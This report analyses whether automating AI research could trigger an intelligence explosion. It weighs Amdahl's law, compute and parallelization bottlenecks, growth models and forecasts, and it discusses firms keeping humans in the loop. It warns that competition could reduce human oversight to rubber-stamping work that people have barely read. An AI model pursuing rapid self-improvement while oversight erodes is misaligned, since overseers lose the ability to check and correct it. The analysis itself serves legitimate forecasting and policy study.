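Jones (2026) makes a similar argument about whole economies in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calling the steps that hold everything else back "weak links". A desktop computer has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

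The idea draws on a theory of economic development named after the O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger. These rubber seals failed in the cold in 1986 and destroyed the shuttle, and the quality of the other parts could not make up for the failure. Jones and Tonetti (2026) express this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* with a production function like the one above and an elasticity below 1. Total output then stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite.

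The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates the size of these effects. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so by Amdahl's formula, making it free and unlimited would raise output by about 2%. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. The constant-elasticity formula gives the same result with an elasticity of 0.2, while with an elasticity of 0.5, output would double.

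Jones and Tonetti choose an elasticity of 0.3 because most studies find an elasticity below 1 between capital and labour, and because the share of US business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing power grew rapidly over that period, but its price fell even faster. An elasticity below 1 predicts this, since an input that becomes abundant earns a smaller share of income when it is a poor substitute for the others. This is reasonable evidence about the economy as a whole, but weak evidence about a laboratory where an extra thousand experiments might make up for a researcher's mediocre guess.

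People whose work is a weak link should also earn more. In a talk on the same work, Jones recalls Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, since the job involves much besides reading scans. If human judgement is the weak link in AI research, pay for good judgement should rise too.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. They disagree partly about the elasticity and partly about whether AI will eventually do the remaining human tasks. Estimating the elasticity can't settle the second question.

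### The bet against Amdahl's law

*AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, brought the law into the debate about AI research in 2025. They estimated how long people would need, without AI's help or more chips, to get from an AI that codes better than any engineer to one far better than the best human at every cognitive task. Their median estimates add up to more than a century. The forecast shortens this to a few years by assuming that AI makes research 5 times faster at the first milestone, then 25, 250 and finally 2,000 times faster.

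Newman (2025) objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speedups require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of the work. Building a model involves collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some will be harder to automate than others. Newman later gave an example in which the work consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the total. If AI barely helps with ten of them, people still have to do at least 1% of the work, and the speedup can't exceed a factor of 100.

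Under Amdahl's law, the forecast can hold only if very little work stays at human speed. In a 2,000-hour working year, a 25-fold speedup allows at most 80 hours of the original work to stay at human speed. A 250-fold speedup allows at most eight hours, and a 2,000-fold speedup allows at most one.

Part of the dispute was about definitions. Ryan Greenblatt replied that *AI 2027*'s "superhuman AI researcher" has to beat people at every research task, including whichever one would otherwise be the bottleneck. At that point the human share is zero, so Amdahl's law no longer caps the speedup, although compute still might. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the objection for the period after each milestone, but still found the largest speedups hard to accept and thought the milestones might take longer to reach. Greenblatt also thought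 the forecast's speedups were too high.

This exchange settles little about a human-bounded loop, where the human share is above zero by definition, but other replies to the law do apply there.

**Researchers can move to work that AI speeds up.** Suppose researchers divide their time evenly between two equally good ways to improve algorithms. AI makes one of them 30 times faster and is useless for the other. If the split stays the same, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.9 times. But if researchers put all their time into the faster one, they could progress up to 30 times as fast.

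The gain of 30 requires that the two lines be substitutes and that the faster one not have diminishing returns. If doubling the effort on a line yields only about 1.7 times the results, the gain falls to about 11. If doubling the results takes four times the effort, the gain is about 4. Some work also has no substitute. A company can abandon one way of improving algorithms, but it can't replace the safety tests on a new model with more algorithm research.

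**Better choices can replace many experiments.** *AI 2027* answers Amdahl's law with a hypothetical AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but poor at carrying them out. Suppose choosing and carrying out experiments each take 50 days of a 100-day project. The AI chooses instantly, and researchers learn three times as much from each experiment it picks, so they need only a third as many. The project then takes about 17 days, a speedup of 6. Amdahl's law would cap the speedup at 2 because it assumes researchers run the same experiments as before.

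Newman answered that research involves too many different activities for progress to be a product of two factors, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late. Anthropic's weak-supervision agents are evidence against the second point, although they had a ready-made score to aim for. The argument Newman was answering requires AI to choose experiments well when no score exists, and such choices make up much of the judgement people still supply in a human-bounded loop.

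A weaker version could work even if people keep making the choices. Agents could run a hundred small trials before a researcher picks the one experiment worth a large budget. The researcher then decides with better evidence, and each human hour produces more. This helps only if the agents condense their results enough that reading them doesn't use up the time saved.

There also has to be a lot of room for better choices. Greenblatt guesses that the best employee of an AI company uses compute ten times as effectively as the median one. An AI that surpassed the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would use compute 100 times as effectively as that employee. This extends a guess about people well beyond the human range, and Greenblatt concedes the extrapolation looks aggressive.

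**AI may be strongest at the slowest step.** One commenter imagined a project in which 199 activities would take people a year each and one would take them 100 years. If all 200 run in parallel, people need 100 years to finish. An AI that is half as fast as people at the 199 activities, but 100 times faster at the slow one, would finish in two years.

The arithmetic is right and consistent with Amdahl's law, because the project it describes has a small human share. The reply holds only if one activity takes nearly all the time and AI is unusually good at it. Newman doubted that AI research has such an activity and asked which one it would be. At Anthropic, at least, code review emerged as the slow step, and people still mattered there.

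Another commenter suggested imagining an AI company with the same chips as OpenAI, but whose staff think and write code 100 times more slowly. It would surely fall far behind, which suggests that a company with much faster researchers would pull far ahead. Under Amdahl's law, however, the two cases aren't symmetric if AI speeds up only part of the work. With a human share of 10%, slowing down the other 90% 100 times makes a project take about 90 times as long, while speeding it up 100 times makes the project only about 9 times faster. The imagined company is slow at everything, but one very slow step is enough to hold back a project, so AI would have to speed up every step to produce a comparable lead.

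### A ceiling that moves

Amdahl's law sets a ceiling for a given division of labour between people and AI, but that division may change, as the one between people and machines has in the wider economy. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, about 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. The exact figure is uncertain because they used an AI research tool to estimate when each task was automated. But it is consistent with Amdahl's law, under which better machines soon stop helping unless they also take on new tasks.

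Halving the human share doubles Amdahl's ceiling. Tadepalli uses the length of tasks AI can complete and the distribution of task lengths in research to estimate how quickly the human share might fall. Each doubling of the length AI can handle would remove about 60% of the remaining human work. Starting from a human share of 20%, one doubling would raise the ceiling from 5 to about 12. AI never takes over every task in this model, but the ceiling can rise without limit as the human share approaches zero. Reaching the higher ceiling would still require enough AI labour to do all the newly automated work.

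The estimate assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But the amount of human judgement a task needs may not depend on its length. Choosing between two experiments can take ten minutes and still need years of experience, while a week of routine data cleaning may need little experience.

Some of the remaining human steps may also delay a project by more than the time they take. Demirer, Horton and colleagues find that the steps done by AI tend to form chains, and that AI is more likely to do a step when it already does the one next to it. One possible reason is that handing work over takes extra work. If a person does one step in the middle of a chain, agents have to stop, explain what they have done and wait. Automating that step removes the handover as well as the human work, so a small change in what AI can do could noticeably shorten a project.

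*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites research in which fast enough automation could, in principle, set off an intelligence explosion despite such bottlenecks. It also notes a lack of direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit progress.

The human share can also rise if automation exposes new work for people, as Toner and colleagues suggested it might. Jones and Tonetti note that adding a new task can easily lower output when tasks depend on one another. Suppose agents cut a project's human work from 10 days to 5, but the new model behaves in ways that existing tests can't measure, and researchers need 5 more days to design better tests. The project again needs 10 days of human work, so the ceiling on the speedup is back where it started, even though AI now does half of the original human work.

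## Whether human attention is the tightest limit, and for how long

Amdahl's law shows how much people could slow AI research, but something else may slow it more. A limit is binding if relaxing it speeds up the research, while relaxing any other limit changes little. If a laboratory has enough chips to run 80 experiments a week and enough researchers to judge 120, chips are the binding limit, and hiring more researchers would not let it complete more experiments. If it then buys enough chips for 200 experiments a week, researchers become the binding limit, and any further chips would sit idle.

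Real laboratories can trade one input for another to some extent, so their limits are less sharp. With the rough weights in Kwa's calculation (0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute), doubling the researchers would make progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling the chips would make it 1.37 times as fast, so neither input alone would cap progress. But the calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, and that value is disputed.

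Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to find the tightest limit, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If a company's managers said that doubling researchers would add hardly any progress, doubling compute would almost double it, and doubling both would double it, compute would be the tightest limit there.

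### Chips for experiments

Someone can think of a better training method in an afternoon, but testing it takes chips and time. The ceilings in Tadepalli's model leave this out, because the model covers only how far AI labour can replace human labour.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much mental labour, while its compute for experiments kept growing at the usual rate. The researchers guessed progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already waiting for chips.

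Even a 20-fold speedup is small compared with a 900-fold increase in labour. The guesses imply that each tenfold increase in labour would make progress only 1.3 to 2.8 times faster.

The researchers disagreed about how much more progress better thinking could get from the same chips. AI could remove subtle bugs, stop unpromising experiments early and try many more ideas on small models, where writing the code usually costs more than running it. One researcher thought people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could choose. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that AI might find more of them. Small experiments can also be misleading, since some methods may only help larger models. For example, training on human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

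The imagined company has no human workers, so these guesses indicate how fast progress could get before chips became the binding limit. If the lowest guess is right, chips would hold progress to twice its old pace, however little people had to do. If the highest is right, a company with a human share of 10% would reach the human limit first, because its researcher speedup can't exceed 10. The interviewers questioned only five people, found through their own professional networks, so the interviews can't settle which guess is closer to the truth. The answers also date from March 2024, before anyone had worked with agents like those of 2026.

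Company spending provides another kind of evidence. Over the decade to 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their equation is

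$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. The slope $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. They estimated it at 2.58, which would mean that more thinking can largely make up for scarce chips.

A second version of their model counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models, rather than raw compute. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. This version's estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

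Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. Their second model calculates the number of large experiments from this ratio, so the assumption fixes that number in advance. The first estimate also depends on how they price compute. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling the findings inconclusive.

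More recent evidence suggests that chips for experiments are not the only limit on AI research. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so it presumably thought the extra AI labour was worth more. But the share may still be small, and OpenAI did not disclose it.

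### The slow corporation

A fuller version of the comparison with a slow-thinking AI company tries to get around the lack of data by imagining three companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. SlowCorp has far less time and fewer, weaker staff. AutomatedCorp has AI researchers in place of people.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
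| Working time | 50 times less | normal | 50 times more |
| Number of researchers | 5 times fewer | normal | 50 times more |
| Quality of researchers | none above the median | mixed | all world-class |
| Guess at the pace of progress | a tenth or less | 1 | at least 10, probably about 20 |

As in the simpler version, SlowCorp would presumably fall far behind NormalCorp. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so AutomatedCorp should pull at least as far ahead. Anyone who expects a much smaller lead has to explain why extra labour would stop helping at just the level companies have now. A civilisation of slower thinkers would be wrong to expect little benefit from becoming as fast as we are.

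One weakness of the SlowCorp comparison is that companies have built their methods around their current mix of people and chips. SlowCorp would have 625,000 high-end chips for each researcher and no good way to use them. If it had developed under those conditions, it would have automated more of its experiments long ago and might do much better. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much a shortage of labour hurts, and so also how much an abundance would help.

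The extra researchers may also repeat one another's work. A thousand groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Economists often model this duplication by raising the number of workers to a power below 1. With a pessimistic power of 0.4, 50 times as many workers provide less than 5 times as much effective research effort. One critic who accepted most of the argument lowered the guess from 20 to 10 for similar reasons.

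The compute behind leading AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, and both labour and chips stayed useful throughout. This makes it less likely that chips will soon be the only thing that matters. But researchers had over a decade to adapt, and a sudden, large increase in AI labour would give them much less time.

AutomatedCorp has no human steps, so its 20-fold speedup is not a forecast for research that is still limited by people. But if the thought experiment is roughly right, the available chips would allow progress ten or more times faster, and people would be the tighter limit until progress reached that speed.

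### Many researchers at once

Duplicating a factory doubles the number of robots made, but two research teams that write the same paper add no more knowledge than one. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that growth models have neglected this difference. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or "parallelization technology", which means the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully side by side, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

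More chips let a company do more training runs at once, but the steps within each run still have to happen in order. The earlier project had ten experiments in a row, with a day of human thought after each. If each experiment takes a week, the project takes 80 days, and an AI that did all the thinking instantly would save only ten days. If each experiment takes an hour, the thinking takes up nearly the whole project. Human attention can therefore be the tightest limit on small experiments and hardly matter for large training runs, even in the same company.

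Work that is split up has to be coordinated. AI systems should be much better at this than human researchers, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this. The similarity is also a disadvantage, because copies of one model share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

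What happens after full automation depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual growth models hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an intelligence explosion can still happen, only later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied which case applies. They could test this by giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when the extra agents mostly duplicate work.

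### Lossy self-improvement

For now, coordinating agents also takes human attention. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Lambert accepts that AI models now help improve themselves, but expects friction to use up more and more of the gains. In his view, the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments would eventually set the pace.

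Lambert describes two other kinds of friction. The first is that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many improvements work together. In the last stage of training, over 90% of the difficulty is gaining the final 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. The second is that people will still argue over who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips, however good the models get.

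Lambert thought it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem. OpenAI has since done that in its search for the Navier–Stokes proof, but that problem had an exact goal, which most questions in AI research lack.

Favaro and Clark, of Anthropic, make a different case against the importance of intuition. Major ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, they say. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If they are right, a shortage of brilliant researchers would delay the next big idea without slowing most of the work. But they may underestimate how much judgement the ordinary work needs, since someone still has to decide which fixes to trust.

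In the essay, Lambert predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. That would rule out an explosion, but Lambert still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

### Diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues that AI progress needs exponentially more resources just to keep its pace. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback from better AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), reports that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per person but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens.

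These figures show that AI activity is a poor measure of research, but they don't show why the number of experiments rose so little. Agents may have done little of value, or researchers may have had plenty of help but too few chips. The count also doesn't measure whether people chose better experiments to run.

Naam's estimate of the feedback is more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose model the essay links to. They calculate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, would have to raise research productivity by 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, so the feedback would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger, and they think it has been strengthening. The gap between 1.7 and Naam's "5 to 10" suggests how rough the inputs are.

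Naam also wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of acceleration. METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled. That estimate counts against Naam's statement but is compatible with Naam's main point, which is about self-sustaining acceleration.

The second essay argues that adding agents makes AI faster at solving problems but helps it much less with harder ones. That would be a serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion. It matters less when research is limited by human attention, because people can supply some of the difficult ideas and mainly need agents for speed. Naam also expects progress to be extremely rapid compared with nearly any other technology.

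### Who chooses the next step

How long human attention remains a limit depends on how quickly AI learns to make researchers' decisions. Anthropic tested Claude models on such decisions using real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

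The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the true improvement could be much larger or smaller than 13 points.

The selection of moments favours the models, because the researcher's choice had room for improvement in every one. To check whether the judge was biased towards other Claude models, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. In that test, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

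Nobody knows in advance which of a researcher's decisions will turn out to be detours. If a tenth of them do and the rest are strong moves, Mythos Preview's idea would be better about 24% of the time. Detours would have to make up about two thirds of the decisions before the model's idea was better more than half the time. These estimates assume that the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview. The judge could also see where the researcher's choice led but had to guess where the model's would have led.

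The results therefore support using the April model for second opinions on these decisions, as long as researchers spend less time reading its suggestions than they save by avoiding detours, but they don't support letting the model make the decisions itself.

Favaro and Clark see the improvement as an early sign that research taste may be something AI fails at for a time and then learns, as it did with explaining jokes. That is plausible for choices within an investigation, but in every session a person had already decided what to investigate, so the test doesn't measure whether Claude could have made that decision.

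### When people might no longer be needed

Predictions of when AI will be able to do the research alone differ by more than a decade. Clark gives a 60% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it intends that system to work under human supervision, so reaching the goal would not necessarily end human involvement in the research.

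The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he had argued for the previous year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

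These forecasts cover different events, and AI could take over AI research well before it surpasses people at everything else. Some of the earlier dates also come from people whose companies are trying to make them come true. But forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, as even Naam concedes, so there is reason not to rely on the later dates either.

How much a research loop limited by human attention could achieve depends on when it ends. If progress stayed at twice its old pace until the end of 2028, the loop would deliver about four years of progress in two. If it continued at that pace until 2040, it would deliver more than 25 years of progress, but over 13 years.

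### Keeping people in the loop by choice

People may stay involved in AI research even after AI can do it without them. Google DeepMind has pledged to continue human oversight. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and the company says the benefits of automated research do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This wait would lengthen a six-month cycle between new models by about 8%. If faster research cut the cycle to one month, the same wait would lengthen it by nearly half.

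A fixed wait could also prevent the most extreme outcome, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this can happen only if the time needed to go around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. That time couldn't fall below 14 days if every developer kept to Anthropic's rule. Progress could still be extremely fast, since each new model might change a great deal.

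But other companies don't have to follow the rule. Favaro and Clark write that a pause by one laboratory would change who is in the lead without giving the world much more time to decide what to do. They think a meaningful slowdown would require several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

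Similar tensions exist within OpenAI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules while the company described how AI was speeding up its research. Later that month, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that AI's ability to do AI research was by far the company's top priority, according to a social media post quoted in the introduction to Naam's first essay.

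As AI improves, a company that keeps people involved in its research falls further behind a rival that involves them less. Suppose people do 10% of the work at one company and 1% at its rival. By Amdahl's formula, when AI does its part of the work 10 times faster, the companies have researcher speedups of 5.3 and 9.2, so the rival is 1.7 times as fast. When AI is 100 times faster, the speedups are 9.2 and 50, and the rival is more than 5 times as fast.

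A company under that pressure could keep its promise in name only, by having people approve more and more work they have barely read. Mandatory rules would reduce the pressure by holding competitors to the same standard, but only where governments could enforce them.

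## What growth looks like when the speedup is capped

Suppose AI makes a field's research ten times as productive, and the human share of the work prevents any further speedup. Progress usually won't stay ten times as fast, because past advances tend to leave harder ones to find, so five calendar years would bring less than fifty years' worth of progress. How many years of progress a capped speedup adds depends mostly on how fast the field's research effort was growing beforehand.

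### Why steady progress takes growing effort

Many growth models of the early 1990s made the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of researchers, so permanently doubling research staff would permanently double the growth rate. Charles Jones argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that this prediction did not fit the record of industrialised economies, and he proposed a modified model.

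In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) later measured how poor the fit was. They estimated US research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the earnings of highly educated workers. Effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, yet productivity growth slowed somewhat. The growth produced per researcher fell by a factor of 41. Similarly, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

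The Jones model fits this pattern. In symbols,

$$\dot A = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta},$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A$ is how much it improves per year and $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how well researchers work side by side. At 1, doubling the effort doubles the year's improvement. Below 1, some of the extra work is duplication. The other parameter, $\beta$, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

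$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

If $\beta$ is zero, a fixed research staff produces steady growth, as in the older models. If $\beta$ is above zero, each advance increases the denominator, so a fixed staff produces slower and slower growth. Growth then holds steady only if research effort keeps growing. When effort grows at rate $n$, the growth rate of technology settles at $\lambda n/\beta$. This long-run rate depends on how fast the research effort grows, not on its size.

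### A lead, a burst, a faster trend or a runaway

People who say that AI will speed up progress may have any of four paths in mind. Suppose a technology improves by 10% a year.

Suppose a technology normally improves by 10% a year. A one-time gain in level might put it five years ahead of where it would have been, after which it would still improve by 10% a year. With a temporarily faster pace, it might improve by 40% a year for a while before slowing back to 10%. With a lasting faster exponential, it might improve by 20% every year, so its lead over the old path would keep growing. In a runaway, the growth rate itself would keep rising, from 10% to 20% to 40% and so on.

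A capped boost to research effort speeds up progress temporarily and leaves a one-time gain in level. Suppose effort jumps tenfold overnight and then grows at its old rate. If parallel work causes no losses, the growth rate jumps tenfold too. But the rapid progress uses up the easier ideas, so $A^{\beta}$ catches up with the larger effort and growth slows. It eventually returns to $\lambda n/\beta$, because effort still grows at rate $n$.

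The faster pace can still last so long that someone could spend a whole career in a temporary burst and take it for the normal trend. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) attribute more than three quarters of US growth since 1950 to rising education and research intensity, neither of which can rise forever. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) concludes that US growth has been well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years.

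Progress can keep growing at a faster exponential rate only if research effort also grows faster. AI research effort has roughly tripled each year, so keeping progress at twice its old pace would require effort to grow ninefold every year.

### What a tenfold boost is worth in years

The following calculation, which is this report's own, applies the Jones model to a field that has been improving steadily while its research effort grew at rate $n$. AI then multiplies all of that effort by $m$ in a single step, after which effort keeps growing at $n$. The calculation assumes that parallel work causes no losses, so $\lambda$ is 1.

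Under these assumptions, $A^{\beta}$ is proportional to all the effort ever spent on the field, so two paths have reached the same level when their total effort is the same. Count the total so far as 1. On the old path, it would be $e^{ny}$ after $y$ years. With the boost, it is $1 + m(e^{nt}-1)$ after $t$ calendar years, because all the work since the boost counts $m$ times. Setting the two equal gives the years of old-pace progress that $t$ calendar years hold:

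$$y = \frac{1}{n}\ln\left(1 + m\left(e^{nt}-1\right)\right).$$

The lead, $y - t$, eventually approaches $\ln(m)/n$ years. The difficulty of finding ideas, $\beta$, does not affect this limit because it slowed the old pace too.

In AI, Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of both research staff and chips at about threefold a year. At that rate, cumulative research effort would grow 243-fold in five years without a boost. With a tenfold boost, it would grow by a factor of 1 + 10 × 242 = 2,421, which would otherwise take 7.1 years. In the US economy, where research effort has grown 4.3% a year, the same boost would fit about 28 years of ordinary productivity growth into five years, and about 43 into ten.

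| Growth of research effort | 1 year holds | 5 years hold | 10 years hold | Eventual lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year (AI) | 2.8 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| 6.8% a year (computer chips) | 7.8 | 24 | 35 | 34 |
| 4.3% a year (US economy) | 8.5 | 28 | 43 | 54 |
| 2% a year (low end for US companies) | 9.2 | 36 | 58 | 115 |

The figure for chips comes from Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in chips fell 6.8% a year while the rate of improvement held steady. Research effort must therefore have grown about as fast as productivity fell. The last row uses 2%, the low end of the 2–5% yearly growth in researchers across 15,000 companies that Chicago Booth reports from the same study.

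The same boost matters far more in slow-growing fields because a year's work there is small compared with all the work that came before. When a field's effort triples every year, two thirds of all its work was done in the past twelve months. The next year's work would triple the total anyway, so doing ten times as much that year only gets the field to where it would have been within three years. When effort grows 4.3% a year, a year's work adds only about 4.4% to a total built up over generations. Ten times as much adds 44%, which would otherwise have taken eight and a half years.

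Early measurements of AI progress could therefore mislead. Over the first six months after a tenfold boost, progress would average almost four times the old pace. The pace would fall to 1.4 times the old one after one year and 1.1 times after two. In the US economy, the pace would still be 3.6 times the old one after five years.

The formula also gives the boost needed to fit twenty years of progress into four. In a field where research effort grows 4.3% a year, a boost of about seven times is enough. In AI, where effort triples each year, the boost would have to be about 44 million times. That number is so large partly because it is based on twenty years of tripling, which would unrealistically make research effort 3.5 billion times as large.

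If the number of staff and chips stopped growing, five years of AI research with a tenfold boost would produce only as much progress as 3.7 years at the old pace. Without the boost, it would produce 1.7 years' worth. So a company could gain a great deal from AI and still slow down because it had run out of money for more chips.

### What makes the boost smaller

The human share limits how much the researchers' part of the work can speed up, but $m$ must multiply all research inputs, including experiments. Kwa's rough rule for AI gives labour a weight of 0.55. If researchers become ten times as productive but get no extra chips, the whole research effort rises only $10^{0.55} \approx 3.5$ times, and five years of AI research produce about six years of progress instead of seven. With the same weight, five years in the US economy would produce 14 years of progress instead of 28.

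Other fields may need experiments even more than this weight implies. If a field can't use more ideas without running more trials, and it can only double the number of trials, then $m$ is 2. The field would then make about nine years' worth of progress in five years, however productive its researchers became.

Losses from parallel work spread the gains over a longer time. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the pessimistic value in the comparison of three imaginary AI companies, a tenfold increase in effort raises the initial pace only 2.5 times, and five years in the US economy bring 12 years of progress instead of 28. The lead takes much longer to build up but still eventually reaches 54 years, because the same losses also slowed the old pace.

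The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) emphasises that the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks all vary between fields. A tenfold boost in software design therefore does not imply a tenfold boost in cancer treatment. The same boost equals more years of normal progress in a slow-growing field, but it may also be harder to achieve there.

### When the cap keeps rising

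Research limited by human bandwidth could sustain faster exponential growth if the cap on its speedup kept rising by a steady percentage each year. Under Amdahl's law, halving the human share of the work every year would double the cap every year. If there were enough AI labour to keep up with the cap, AI research effort would grow sixfold a year instead of threefold, and progress would eventually settle at about 1.6 times its old pace. In a field where effort had grown 4.3% a year, the same halving would eventually make progress about 17 times as fast as before.

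This could continue only as long as the human share kept halving. A share that starts at 20% falls to about 0.6% after five halvings. If some steps always need a person, for practical or legal reasons, the share stops falling and the pace drops back.

In Tadepalli's terms, raising the cap takes better capability, meaning that AI can do a larger share of research tasks. Better efficiency (more research from each unit of compute) works like population growth among automated researchers, which only brings research closer to the cap.

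### When better AI adds to the effort

The boost considered so far comes from outside the model. But in AI research, progress itself adds to the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback must be for acceleration to sustain itself.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency, $A$, rises by 1%. AI capability, $C$, then rises by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ percent. Each percent of capability adds $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ percent to research effort, and each percent of effort adds $\lambda$ percent to the flow of improvements. At the same time, the remaining ideas are harder to find, which takes $\beta$ percent off the growth rate. Growth speeds up if the gain is larger than the loss, that is, if

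$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first factor, $\lambda/\beta$, is the return to research, the percentage gain in efficiency that one percent more effort eventually brings. The second is how strongly effort responds to capability, and the third is how strongly capability responds to efficiency.

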